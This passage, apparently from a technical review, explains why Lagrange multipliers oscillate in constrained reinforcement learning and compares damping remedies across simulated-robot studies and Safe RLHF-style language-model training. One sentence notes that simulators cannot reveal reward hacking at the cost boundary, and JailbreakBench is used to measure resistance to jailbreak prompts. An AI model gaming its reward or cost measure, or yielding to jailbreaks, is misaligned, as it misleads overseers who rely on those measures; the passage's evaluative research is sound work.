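Switching is slower than ordinary gradient descent, which needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best value of a smooth convex function. Upadhyay and colleagues give reasons to think that switching needs about 1/ε² steps even when reward and cost are both smooth, because the update direction changes abruptly at the limit. They therefore propose soft switching, which blends the reward and cost directions in proportions that vary gradually near the limit. On random ten-variable problems, soft switching converged faster and more smoothly than hard switching, which needed smaller steps to avoid large oscillations.

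However, soft switching does not remove all cycling. With more than one parameter, the blended update usually has the same kind of rotating component that makes multipliers circle a solution. In the same experiments, reward and cost began to oscillate as the policy approached the limit, and the swings grew as the switch became sharper. A cost curve from a switching method can therefore show slow waves as well as a sawtooth.

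### A small change in weight, a large change in behavior

Language models choose among responses, so a problem with two responses is a better guide to them than a single number x. Suppose a prompt has a risky answer with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe answer with reward 0 and cost 0. The policy is the share p of risky answers, and the limit is p ≤ 0.3. With a weight λ on the cost, training maximizes:

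p − λp = (1 − λ)p

The highest-scoring policy always gives the risky answer when the penalty weight λ is below 1 and never gives it when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same. The best feasible policy gives the risky answer 30% of the time, and no value of λ makes it the unique optimum.

A KL term turns the jump into a steep slope. Li and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy with such a term. Multiply each response's probability under the starting model by exp(score/β), where β is the KL weight and the score is the reward minus λ times the cost, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gives the risky answer 30% of the time, this becomes:

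p = 0.3·e^((1−λ)/β) / (0.3·e^((1−λ)/β) + 0.7)

| Weight λ | Risky share, no KL term | Risky share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 34% |
| 1.00 | any | 30% |
| 1.01 | 0% | 26% |
| 1.10 | 0% | 5% |

To keep the risky share between 25% and 30%, the designer has to choose λ between 1 and about 1.013. Increasing β to 0.5 makes the choice much easier, because λ = 0.9 then gives 34% and λ = 1.1 gives 26%. But a KL term that strong holds the policy close to the starting model whatever the reward and cost are. If the starting model gave the risky answer 60% of the time, the smallest λ that meets the limit would rise from 1.06 at β = 0.05 to 1.63 at β = 0.5.

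The same steepness affects methods that adjust the multiplier λ. As λ drifts from 0.9 to 1.1, the favored policy changes from mostly risky to almost entirely safe, so a slow oscillation in λ can look like a sudden switch in behavior.

### Zero duality gap and the need for mixtures

It might seem that the multiplier formulation has lost the original problem, since no weight selects its solution. In one respect it has not. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. D(λ) can never be lower than the best feasible reward, because at a feasible policy the term −λ(J_C − d) is zero or positive. The difference between the lowest D(λ) and the best feasible reward is the duality gap. In the two-answer problem:

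D(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.3λ

Its lowest value is 0.3, at λ = 1. The best feasible reward is also 0.3, so there is no gap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for any constrained Markov decision process in which rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare. The proof relies on mixing policies. For any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies, there is a single policy that visits each state and takes each action there exactly that often. Its reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. A graph of the best achievable reward against the cost limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which makes it concave, as a zero gap requires.

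For policies with a limited number of parameters, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the parameters can reproduce an arbitrary policy. They add that neural policies in practice often output only the mean of a distribution, sometimes with its variance, so they can't represent every mixture. This objection applies less to language models because they assign a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The result also depends on a known environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem in which the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain and the gap is not zero.

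A zero gap guarantees that the correct weight gives the correct reward, but training with that weight may still find the wrong policy. In the two-answer problem at λ = 1, the 30% policy maximizes the weighted objective, but so do the policies that always or never give the risky answer. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why such ties are likely to be common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and so does the weighted problem for any λ. But the constrained problem often has only randomized solutions, and in those cases the correct weight must leave several policies tied.

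One example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available options with equal probability at every location. With fixed weights below 1 on both regions, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one region has the larger weight and that weight is above 1, the robot stays there forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies score equally.

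Their solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training. During training, the policy receives the multipliers as an extra input and learns the best behavior for each setting of them. After training, the multipliers rise and fall with how well the robot has met its requirements so far, and the policy switches behavior when they cross 1. Under their assumptions, the robot's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and its expected reward is within a small, known distance of the best possible. In a larger version with four regions, all 100 test runs met all four requirements.

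Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran ordinary multiplier training on the three-location problem. The policy switched in the same way but more slowly, because it had to relearn its behavior each time. One multiplier crossed 1 at about trial 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about trial 390,000. Stopping at either point would give a policy that either always stays in a region or never does.

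Switching behavior during deployment suits a patrol robot better than a chat assistant. In the two-answer problem, a switching assistant would give only risky answers for a while and then only safe ones, in a ratio of three to seven. The average would meet the limit, but users would get very different behavior depending on when they asked.

### Trade-offs that weighted sums miss

Mixing is not always possible. A network pruned to fit on a phone, for example, has one size. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small problem of this kind:

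minimize cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

For ε = 0.5 the solution is x = π/6, where the objective is 0.866. A fixed weight w gives the sum cos(x) + w·sin(x), which is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one end. Below w = 1 training goes to x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and exceeds the limit of 0.5. Above w = 1 it goes to x = 0, which is as cautious as possible. The correct multiplier is 0.577, and using it as a fixed weight also gives π/2. No fixed weight makes the solution optimal here, whereas in the two-answer problem the best policy at least tied for optimal at the correct weight.

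The problem has a duality gap, since the best bound any weight gives is 0.5 and the true optimum is 0.866. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half would give an average objective of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.5. Random mixtures would therefore close the gap, as they do in a constrained Markov decision process, but a designer who must pick one x can't use them.

More generally, a weighted sum finds only the points where the trade-off curve bulges toward better outcomes. Plain multiplier updates also fail on this problem, because they oscillate or stop at an end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct x at every limit they tested when they damped the multiplier enough.

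### Fixed penalties or constraints

Ramirez and colleagues use this example in arguing that a fixed weighted sum is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Besides missing solutions, it makes the designer search for a weight that has no meaning of its own. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried the same 20 numbers first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for updating a multiplier. No fixed weight brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight up, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%.

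That comparison favors the multiplier somewhat. Its runs ended at a multiplier of about 1.83, and the paper acknowledges that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a fixed weight that works. The test also used a linear model, 400 data points and exact gradients, so it had none of the noise that disturbs multipliers in reinforcement learning. The paper's strongest point is how much searching a fixed weight can require. In another experiment, finding a weight that left about half of a network's connections active took seven full training runs.

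They also argue that a limit makes developers more accountable, because it is a public statement that anyone can check against the finished model, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. This seems right, although a developer who trains with a fixed penalty can still publish a limit and test the model against it.

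Fixed penalties are still useful because they suit preferences that have no natural threshold, they fit existing training code, and a moderately tuned weight is often good enough. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge these advantages. They also acknowledge that multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and that a limit met in training may be violated on new data. Their criticism does not cover penalties on the violation itself, such as quadratic and kinked penalties. A kinked penalty has a fixed weight but keeps the limit in the objective, so it is a third option besides a weighted sum and a multiplier.

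Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested fixed weights under noisier conditions in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On eight simulated robot tasks, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights, selected the best weight for each of two cost limits, and compared it with a standard multiplier and a PID-controlled one. Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the fixed weight earned the highest reward in 2 of the 16 cases, the standard multiplier in 7 and the PID version in 6. In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit.

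The selected weights also missed the limit in both directions. They exceeded it in 7 cases, but on all four speed-limited tasks with a limit of 25, they gave average costs below 7. The standard multiplier exceeded the limit in 4 cases, never by more than about 11%, and the PID version exceeded it in 7, so adjusting the weight did not guarantee compliance. Results also varied widely between repeated runs. On a simulated running robot with a limit of 400, the fixed weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so a weight that met the limit on average could still produce individual policies far above it.

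## Experiments in simulated robotics: measuring and damping the oscillation

Most direct measurements of oscillation come from simulated robots. Stooke and colleagues made the foundational measurements in July 2020 on Safety Gym, a set of tasks that OpenAI researchers had released the year before. A robot moves around an open arena, earning a little reward for heading toward a goal and much more for reaching it. Hazards often lie on the direct route, and touching one adds cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged walker with 12 joints.

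With an ordinary multiplier, the cost in most tasks either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. The run in which the multiplier lagged by a quarter of a cycle came from a task where Doggo presses buttons, and similar swings appeared in that task at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. If the excess cost follows sin(t), its running total follows −cos(t), which is the same wave a quarter of a cycle later. Sampling noise alone would not produce such a regular lag.

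These plots are useful because they show individual runs. Separate runs swing at different times, so their average looks smoother than any one of them. If ten runs have equally large swings with random timing, the swings in their average are typically about a third as large.

### PID control, term by term

Control engineers call a rule that responds only to a running total *integral control*. They often add a proportional term and a derivative term, and the combination is PID control. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. After each round of training they compute the excess cost Δ and update:

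Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,previous))

The fixed gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is essentially the ordinary multiplier with step size K_I.

The integral term K_I·I provides the steady penalty that keeps the cost at the limit. Without it, the multiplier would be zero whenever the cost was at the limit, and training to increase the reward would raise the cost again.

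The proportional term K_P·Δ depends only on the current excess, not on a total accumulated from past violations. It is therefore largest when the violation is largest and disappears as soon as the violation ends.

The derivative term penalizes a rising cost even while the policy is within the limit. The inner max sets this term to zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows a return to safety.

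Because each cost estimate is noisy, the team smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with running averages and measured the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

### Where the extra damping comes from

In continuous time, the proportional term adds the violation's rate of change to the multiplier's:

λ̇ = αg + βġ, where ġ = ∇gᵀẋ

Here α corresponds to K_I and β to K_P. The policy still follows ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g. Differentiating that equation gives

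ẍ = −Aẋ − λ̇∇g

and substituting the new λ̇ gives the oscillator equation with one extra term:

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

The extra friction is β∇g∇gᵀ. For a policy changing with velocity v, it removes energy at the rate β(∇g·v)², which is never negative. It therefore damps any change in the policy that alters the cost and leaves other changes alone. It doesn't move the solution, because ġ, the cost's rate of change, is zero there.

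In the running example ∇g = 1, so the friction rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + β. The swings stop repeating when the friction reaches 2√α = 1, which requires β = 0.8. The augmented Lagrangian needed the same value for c. Starting again from x = 1 with an empty running total:

| | Integral only | With β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier at the start | 0 | 0.40 |
| Time when the cost first reaches the limit | 3.6 | 3.3 |
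| Multiplier at that moment | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Lowest cost afterwards | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Next peak in cost | 0.64 | none |

The penalty now starts high and has almost fallen to its correct value of 0.1 by the time the cost reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues took eight policy steps per multiplier update, so the equivalence with the augmented Lagrangian does not apply to their runs. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases. The proportional term still damped the oscillations in Stooke and colleagues' simulated robotics experiments.

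The derivative term adds K_D·ẋ to the penalty only while the cost is rising. Solving for ẋ shows that this slows the rise by a factor of 1 + K_D. With K_D = 1, the cost in the running example would climb at half speed and fall at full speed. The experimental results are consistent with this. On the button task, the derivative term removed overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral control. When the team raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on one task, the cost climbed gradually to its new level, which would give whoever is monitoring a real robot more time to step in.

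### Why a faster multiplier lowers reward

A designer could also increase K_I without adding the new terms. Stooke and colleagues tried values across several orders of magnitude on a task in which Doggo walks to a series of goals under a cost limit of 50. As K_I rose, the swings became smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the reward eventually fell.

In the spring analogy, α is the stiffness of the spring, so a larger α makes the swings smaller. If the cost in the running example reaches the limit from below while the multiplier is still zero, it peaks at 0.65 with α = 0.25 but at 0.52 with α = 25, because the multiplier reaches the necessary strength much sooner.

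The lost reward comes from noise in the measured cost. Each update used about 13,000 simulated steps, or roughly 13 episodes, and the simulator placed the hazards at random in each episode, so the measured cost varied even when the policy did not. Integral control adds K_I times each measurement error to the multiplier, so increasing K_I a hundredfold makes the resulting random changes in the multiplier a hundred times larger.

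To see what this does to learning, it helps to know that the team rescaled the objective so that a large multiplier would not produce huge policy updates:

maximize (1 − u)·J_R − u·J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ)

The weight on reducing cost is u. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 19, only 5% of the weight is left for reward. On the button task with K_I = 0.1, u jumped between its extremes during the first 500 updates, and as a result many updates almost ignored either the cost or the reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u stayed fairly steady, and the robot kept learning from the reward at every update.

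With the fast multiplier, the cost curve looked good and showed no visible oscillation. The problem appeared only in the multiplier's curve and the final reward, so it is worth plotting all three.

Stooke and colleagues also added up the violations over all of training in four tasks, averaging four runs per setting. Adding a proportional term lowered the total for every K_I below 0.1, above which the integral term dominated. In the goal task, it reduced most oscillations to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001. With the proportional term, K_I can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more without much harm.

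### The remaining tuning problems

In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) compared update rules for the multiplier on a small classification problem whose correct multipliers they could calculate. They tuned each rule, including two kinds of momentum and the popular optimizer Adam, by grid search. Only their own rule, a proportional-integral controller with a smoothed proportional term, converged to the correct multipliers. Momentum is the standard remedy for slow or erratic training, but it bases each change on past changes, which if anything makes the lag worse.

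They also examined a shortcut that resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the model satisfies the limit. This removes the accumulated total, but a noisy measurement can trigger the reset while the limit is still violated. Their experiments covered classifiers, sparse networks and fairness constraints, not robots, so they support the general explanation of oscillation but provide little evidence about what gains a robot needs.

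A large violation at the start of training causes another problem. If the limit is tight and the first policy is very unsafe, the integral term can grow rapidly before the policy has had time to improve. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running total with a weighted average of past violations:

I ← I + w·(Δ − I)

This stops the buildup, but like the leaking multiplier in the theory above, it lets the cost settle slightly over the limit.

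*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced a later suite of robot tasks, warns that too high a proportional gain also makes the multiplier oscillate, and that too high a derivative gain makes it overreact to noise. PID control thus replaces one sensitive setting with three less sensitive ones that still matter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls oscillation a serious issue for these methods.

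### Two later comparisons

The *Case Study* from OmniSafe, a widely used library for safe reinforcement learning, supports the 2020 result. It compares several algorithms on four tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. The ordinary multiplier, combined with the common reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, produced large swings in cost and the most extreme violations. PID control markedly reduced the extremes.

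The comparison shows the distribution of all episode costs during training, after removing points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This removes some of the worst violations, which matter most when comparing safety. The distribution also doesn't show the order of the episodes, so a run that oscillated could look the same as one that was unsafe early and safe later.

The comparison by Spoor and colleagues, which took 2,480 training runs on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with ten for every setting, was less favorable to PID control. No method won consistently, and the best one could change with the cost limit even within a single task. The results for PointGoal1, in which a simple robot navigates to goals among hazards, show how large the differences were:

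| Method | Cost at limit 10 | Reward | Cost at limit 25 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 8.5 | 5.8 | 25.5 | 23.8 |
| Standard multiplier | 9.1 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| PID | 27.5 | 22.3 | 30.8 | 24.7 |

All three methods exceeded the cost limit of 25 on average, two of them only slightly. With a limit of 10, the PID version's cost was almost three times the limit.

The gains probably explain much of this. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, so their "PID" controller had no derivative term. The standard multiplier's step size was 0.035, or 350 times K_I. The small gains made the PID multiplier too slow to reach the necessary strength in time. A PointGoal1 run had about 1,750 multiplier updates, so an excess of 17 throughout the run would have raised the integral term only from 1 to about 4, while the best fixed weight for that limit was 4.67.

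The proportional term was even weaker. At an excess of 17, it added a negligible 0.0017 to the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, which are at least 250 times larger after adjusting for their division of all costs by ten. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two studies scaled rewards differently, but the later study's controller clearly had very little of the damping that made the earlier one work.

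The studies also measured different things. Spoor and colleagues averaged the cost over the last 5% of training, which is a sensible way to test whether a method ends near the limit but a poor way to detect oscillation, because a cost that swings evenly around 25 has the same average as one that stays at 25. Their results therefore qualify the 2020 finding without refuting it. PID control with weak gains can be worse than the multiplier it is meant to improve, and default gains may not work. They acknowledge that they tested only one setting, which they describe as the most common in practice.

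A method's ranking can depend on the cost limit, because a small error in the multiplier can matter much more where reward changes steeply with the limit than where it barely changes. In PointCircle1, where a robot moves around a circular track, reward falls steeply as the limit drops below about 20 but rises little as the limit increases above that. The best fixed weights also vary by task, ranging from 0.73 to 4.33 across the eight tasks at a limit of 25, so a weight that works well on one task is a poor guide to what another needs. The paper recommends testing every method at two or more limits per task, such as 20 and 150 for PointCircle1.

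### Estimating what pushes the cost

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., January 2026) proposed a controller meant to need less tuning, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller treats every influence on the cost other than the multiplier as a single unknown disturbance, estimates that disturbance from recent costs, and sets the multiplier to cancel it.

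The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target r that starts at the current cost and tightens gradually. If the cost starts at J₀ and is not yet changing, the target at time t is

r(t) = d + (J₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 60, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50. This avoids a sudden large penalty at the start, at the price of tolerating some violation early on.

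Writing e for J_C − r, the multiplier is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)·e + (k_d + ω)·ė + ωk_p·∫e − r̈

where k_p and k_d are gains and ω sets how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts. The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral control. If r is fixed at d and ω is constant, the rule is ordinary PID control. What the method adds is the gradual target and an ω that training recalculates from recent changes in cost. Both additions seem to help. In one set of PPO runs on RacecarGoal, in which a simulated race car drives to goals, 33% of training episodes exceeded the limit with the full method, between 54% and 65% with either addition removed, and 79% with the PID baseline.

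The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These figures match one comparison with PID control on RacecarGoal, using the best of three values for k_p:

| RacecarGoal with PPO | PID | ADRC, best k_p | PID, five runs | ADRC, default, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes over the limit | 79% | 20% | 72% | 47% |
| Average excess | 23.9 | 2.5 | 27.1 | 12.3 |
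| Average cost (limit 25) | 46.4 | 15.4 | 49.0 | 30.1 |

The paper's appendix lists the same three ADRC results under a different task and algorithm, where the PID baseline was much better and the reductions would be 47%, 48% and 30%. The five-run comparison with default settings is a safer guide. Its reductions of 35%, 55% and 39% are still substantial, although results varied widely between runs and the average cost during training stayed above the limit.

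The method needs tuning too. On CarPush, where a car pushes a box to a goal, 67% of PID episodes exceeded the limit with k_p = 1, compared with 86% for PPO.

These numbers also don't measure oscillation directly. The share of episodes over the limit includes the early phase, when every method is still learning. And because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy exactly at the limit might exceed it in about half its episodes. Getting that share close to zero usually requires keeping the average cost well below the limit. On a hopping-robot task, ADRC with TRPO, a relative of PPO, cut the share from 39% to 1%, but the average cost was only 12 against a limit of 25, and reward fell by a quarter. On a swimming task, the same combination reduced violations and raised reward by 29%.

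The paper proves, only for a simplified model in which the multiplier acts directly on the cost's acceleration, that the cost stays near its target. It presents this model as a local approximation and does not claim global convergence for neural policies.

### A multiplier for every state

All of these controllers adjust a single number. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues tested their remedy for networks of multipliers, where an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states. Their May 2026 experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each. They built their method and the other multiplier methods on the same base algorithm, soft actor-critic, so that differences in results would come mainly from how each method handled safety.

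An ordinary multiplier network and an ordinary single multiplier both oscillated severely. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method partly damped the oscillation but often reduced reward. The new method was steadier and had the best overall balance of reward and cost. The comparison with single-multiplier methods is imperfect because they limit the average cost, while a multiplier network limits the cost from each state.

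The most informative test changed only how the network learns its multipliers. Write F(s) for the expected future cost from state s, relative to what the limit allows, and ρ for the strength of the quadratic penalty. The method calculates a target for each state,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ·F(s))

and trains the network to match it. When the team kept the quadratic penalty but went back to ordinary gradient ascent on the network's parameters, the oscillations grew. The quadratic term is therefore not enough by itself once a network has to produce the multipliers. A gradient step meant to raise the penalty in one state changes parameters that all states share, so the size of the change in any particular state is hard to control.

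Maps of the learned multipliers show the spreading error. In a navigation task, the ordinary network separated obstacles from open space poorly, and it assigned high penalties almost everywhere when the robot moved fast. Training on such penalties gives a policy an incentive to avoid safe areas. With the new method, higher speeds raised the penalties around the obstacles, where the robot needs more distance to brake, and lowered them inside the obstacles, where a fast robot spends less time.

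### What a simulator leaves out

This kind of evidence depends on repeating training runs that each take little compute. Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 runs at about 23 processor-core-hours each, or 57,000 in total, and few research groups could train a large language model that many times. Simulation also gives the true cost by definition, because a violation is whatever the simulator counts. The cost curves are therefore trustworthy, but for the same reason these experiments cannot reveal reward hacking at the boundary.

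Another difference is that the robots in the 2020 experiments began with random networks and learned the task and the limit together, whereas a language model already has most of its abilities before safety training begins. The KL term also adds damping that the robots lacked. Specific gains are therefore unlikely to transfer. A proportional gain of 1 that suits a count of collisions has no particular meaning on the scale of a learned cost model. The test for oscillation transfers more easily, because anyone who records the cost and the multiplier during training can check whether one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle.

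## Experiments on language models: helpfulness with a limit on harm

Few teams that train language models under a limit on harm publish both the cost and the multiplier, so outsiders can rarely run that test. This line of work began with Safe RLHF in October 2023, and most later methods build on its data or models.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues tested whether separate labels for helpfulness and harm were worth the extra effort. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but 62% when they gave one overall preference. Training on the overall preference made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

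Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy update gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), as in the robot experiments of Stooke and colleagues. The multiplier update is

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(J_C − d)

where J_C is a moving average of recent scores from the cost model. Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ never reaches zero, and it moves faster when it is large. For small steps, each update changes λ by about αλ²(J_C − d). At λ = 1 this is the ordinary rule, but at λ = 0.1 the multiplier moves a hundred times more slowly. A multiplier that has fallen a long way while the model was safe therefore recovers slowly if harm returns.

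The moving average filters out some of the noise that made fast multipliers erratic in the robot experiments, but it also delays the signal. In the oscillator equation, a delay of τ subtracts about ατ from the friction, whereas a proportional term adds to it. In the running example, a delay of 0.8 units of time, a sixteenth of a cycle, is enough to cancel the friction.

Dai and colleagues used α = 0.01 in the first round of training and 0.04 in the next two. If the average cost stayed 1 above the limit, λ would take about 50 updates to double from 1 in the first round and about 12 in the later rounds.

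After three rounds, human raters judged 2.45% of the model's responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. They also found the new model considerably more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, however, the team wrote new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, collected new labels and retrained the reward and cost models. It also lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3. The fall in harm therefore reflects the whole procedure, and it is unknown how much the multiplier contributed.

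The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the multiplier. The team tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but their gains were still smaller than Safe RLHF's.

It is slightly puzzling that no fixed weight did as well as Safe RLHF. If Safe RLHF had converged, its final policy would also be optimal for a fixed weight equal to its final multiplier, so some fixed weight should do about as well. The grid may have been too coarse, since it has nothing between 2 and 5. The difference may also come from the KL term, which Safe RLHF splits between reward and cost so that its weight stays at 0.05 whatever the value of λ. The formula for the fixed-weight runs doesn't divide by 1 + λ, so at a weight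 of 100 the cost signal is huge and the KL term hardly restrains the model. The experiment does show that adjusting the weight during training avoids a search for a good fixed weight, since five of the seven guesses were clearly bad.

Dai and colleagues published one plot of the multiplier λ alongside the smoothed cost. They present it as evidence that λ falls once the model meets the limit, as it should in any working Lagrangian method. A single rise and fall is not oscillation, but smoothing the cost can hide fast swings. The plot also covers only the first round, when the multiplier's step size was a quarter of its later value and the policy's learning rate shrank towards the end of training. In the later rounds the learning rate stayed constant, so those rounds were more likely to end mid-swing.

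### Making the standard method fail on purpose

Li and colleagues (February 2026) tested the optimistic remedy on a model of the same size. Where the standard method uses the current gradient g_t to update the multiplier, theirs uses

2g_t − g_{t−1}

This is the optimistic update described earlier, with ω = η. In the running example with a step size of 1, the swings grow by about 2.5% per update under the standard method, but shrink by about 7% when the multiplier uses this rule. On the problem with two possible responses, where the standard method never settles, the full optimistic method converges to the correct policy.

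For the larger experiment, the team trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The optimistic method ended within the limit and kept a competitive reward. The standard method ended less safe and scored worse on both helpfulness and safety in the final evaluation.

The step sizes matter a great deal here:

| | Safe RLHF | Li and colleagues |
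|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00000965 | 0.00005 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01, then 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Change in λ after one update, from λ = 1 with an excess of 1 | +1%, then +4% | +65% |

Li and colleagues state that they chose these values to make the standard method unstable. This is a fair way to test a remedy, and it shows that instability can occur in a 7-billion-parameter model, but not how often it occurs at the step sizes people normally use.

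The cause of the failure isn't certain either. The published curves show reward and cost but not the multiplier, so readers can't check for the quarter-cycle lag. A policy learning rate five times the usual one can damage a language model on its own. The optimistic run used the same learning rate and did well, which suggests the multiplier was the cause, but a plot of λ would be stronger evidence. The evaluation also relied on learned reward and cost models, with no human ratings.

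The experiment used a simpler algorithm than the one in the proof. The proof covers a method that forecasts both the policy and the multiplier and takes carefully scaled policy steps, while the 7-billion-parameter runs used PPO for the policy and forecast only the multiplier's gradient. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the practical rule than the theorem is.

### A fixed penalty that applies only above the limit

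Pandit and colleagues removed the multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF (October 2025), applies the rectified penalty with a fixed weight of 20 whenever the average cost of a small batch of responses is over the limit.

They also replaced the cost model. Theirs is a classifier, trained on 2,500 labeled examples, that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, so costs run from 0 to 1. To separate the effects of the two changes, the team trained four models and had people judge the responses, first on its own prompts and then on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training:

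| Cost model | Training rule | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

An independent safety classifier ranked the four models in the same order on JailbreakBench. The failure rate on that benchmark fell from 43.0% for the model in the first row to 8.5% for the model in the last.

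The fixed penalty helped with both cost models, but much more with the new one, where it added 18 to 21 percentage points. Scale may explain part of this difference, because Safe RLHF's costs range over several units, while the new costs can exceed the limit by only a fraction of 1. With a step size that suits the old scale, the multiplier would change too slowly on the new one, so unless the team retuned the step size, a multiplier can do better than the third row shows. The results also cover only finished models, so they are good evidence that the method produces safer responses, but not that its training is smoother.

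The theorem guarantees that the cost exceeds its limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε. The training settings clip reward scores at 50, so R_max is 50. With a weight of 20, the guarantee allows an excess of up to 2.5, which does not restrict a cost that cannot be greater than 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require a weight of 1,000. The proof also implicitly assumes that the best feasible policy has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the required weight doubles. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they use a moderate weight in practice and do not use R_max.

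The theory of exact penalties gives a better reason to expect a weight of 20 to work, because the weight only has to exceed λ*. The graph of best reward against cost limit is concave, so λ* is at most the graph's average slope between a cost of zero and the limit. If the limit is 0.4 and a model that refuses everything has zero cost, then λ* is at most the reward lost by refusing everything, divided by 0.4. A weight of 20 is therefore enough if that loss is below 8 points of average reward, which seems plausible but would need checking. The argument applies only to the best policy under the penalty, which training may not find.

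The settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5. Under Safe RLHF's formula, which adds the threshold to the cost instead of subtracting it, these correspond to cost limits of 0.4 and 0.5. Negative limits would keep the penalty on permanently, since costs are never negative. Even the stricter limit is loose, because a model could satisfy it while giving harmful responses 40% of the time. However, only 6% of the final model's responses to the team's own prompts were unsafe.

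Small batches might account for the difference. Suppose the algorithm judges four responses at a time, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.4. Two harmful responses then put a batch over the limit. If 10% of all responses are harmful, this happens in about 5% of batches, so a penalty weight of 20 applied only in those batches averages about 1. If an average weight of 1 is enough to balance the reward, training settles near 10% harm, far below the limit. Sampling noise would thus make the average penalty rise gradually with the harm rate instead of switching on abruptly at the limit. This reduces chattering but also makes the limit a poor guide to the final harm rate. The calculation is rough, because the cost gradient in a batch with several harmful responses is larger than average.

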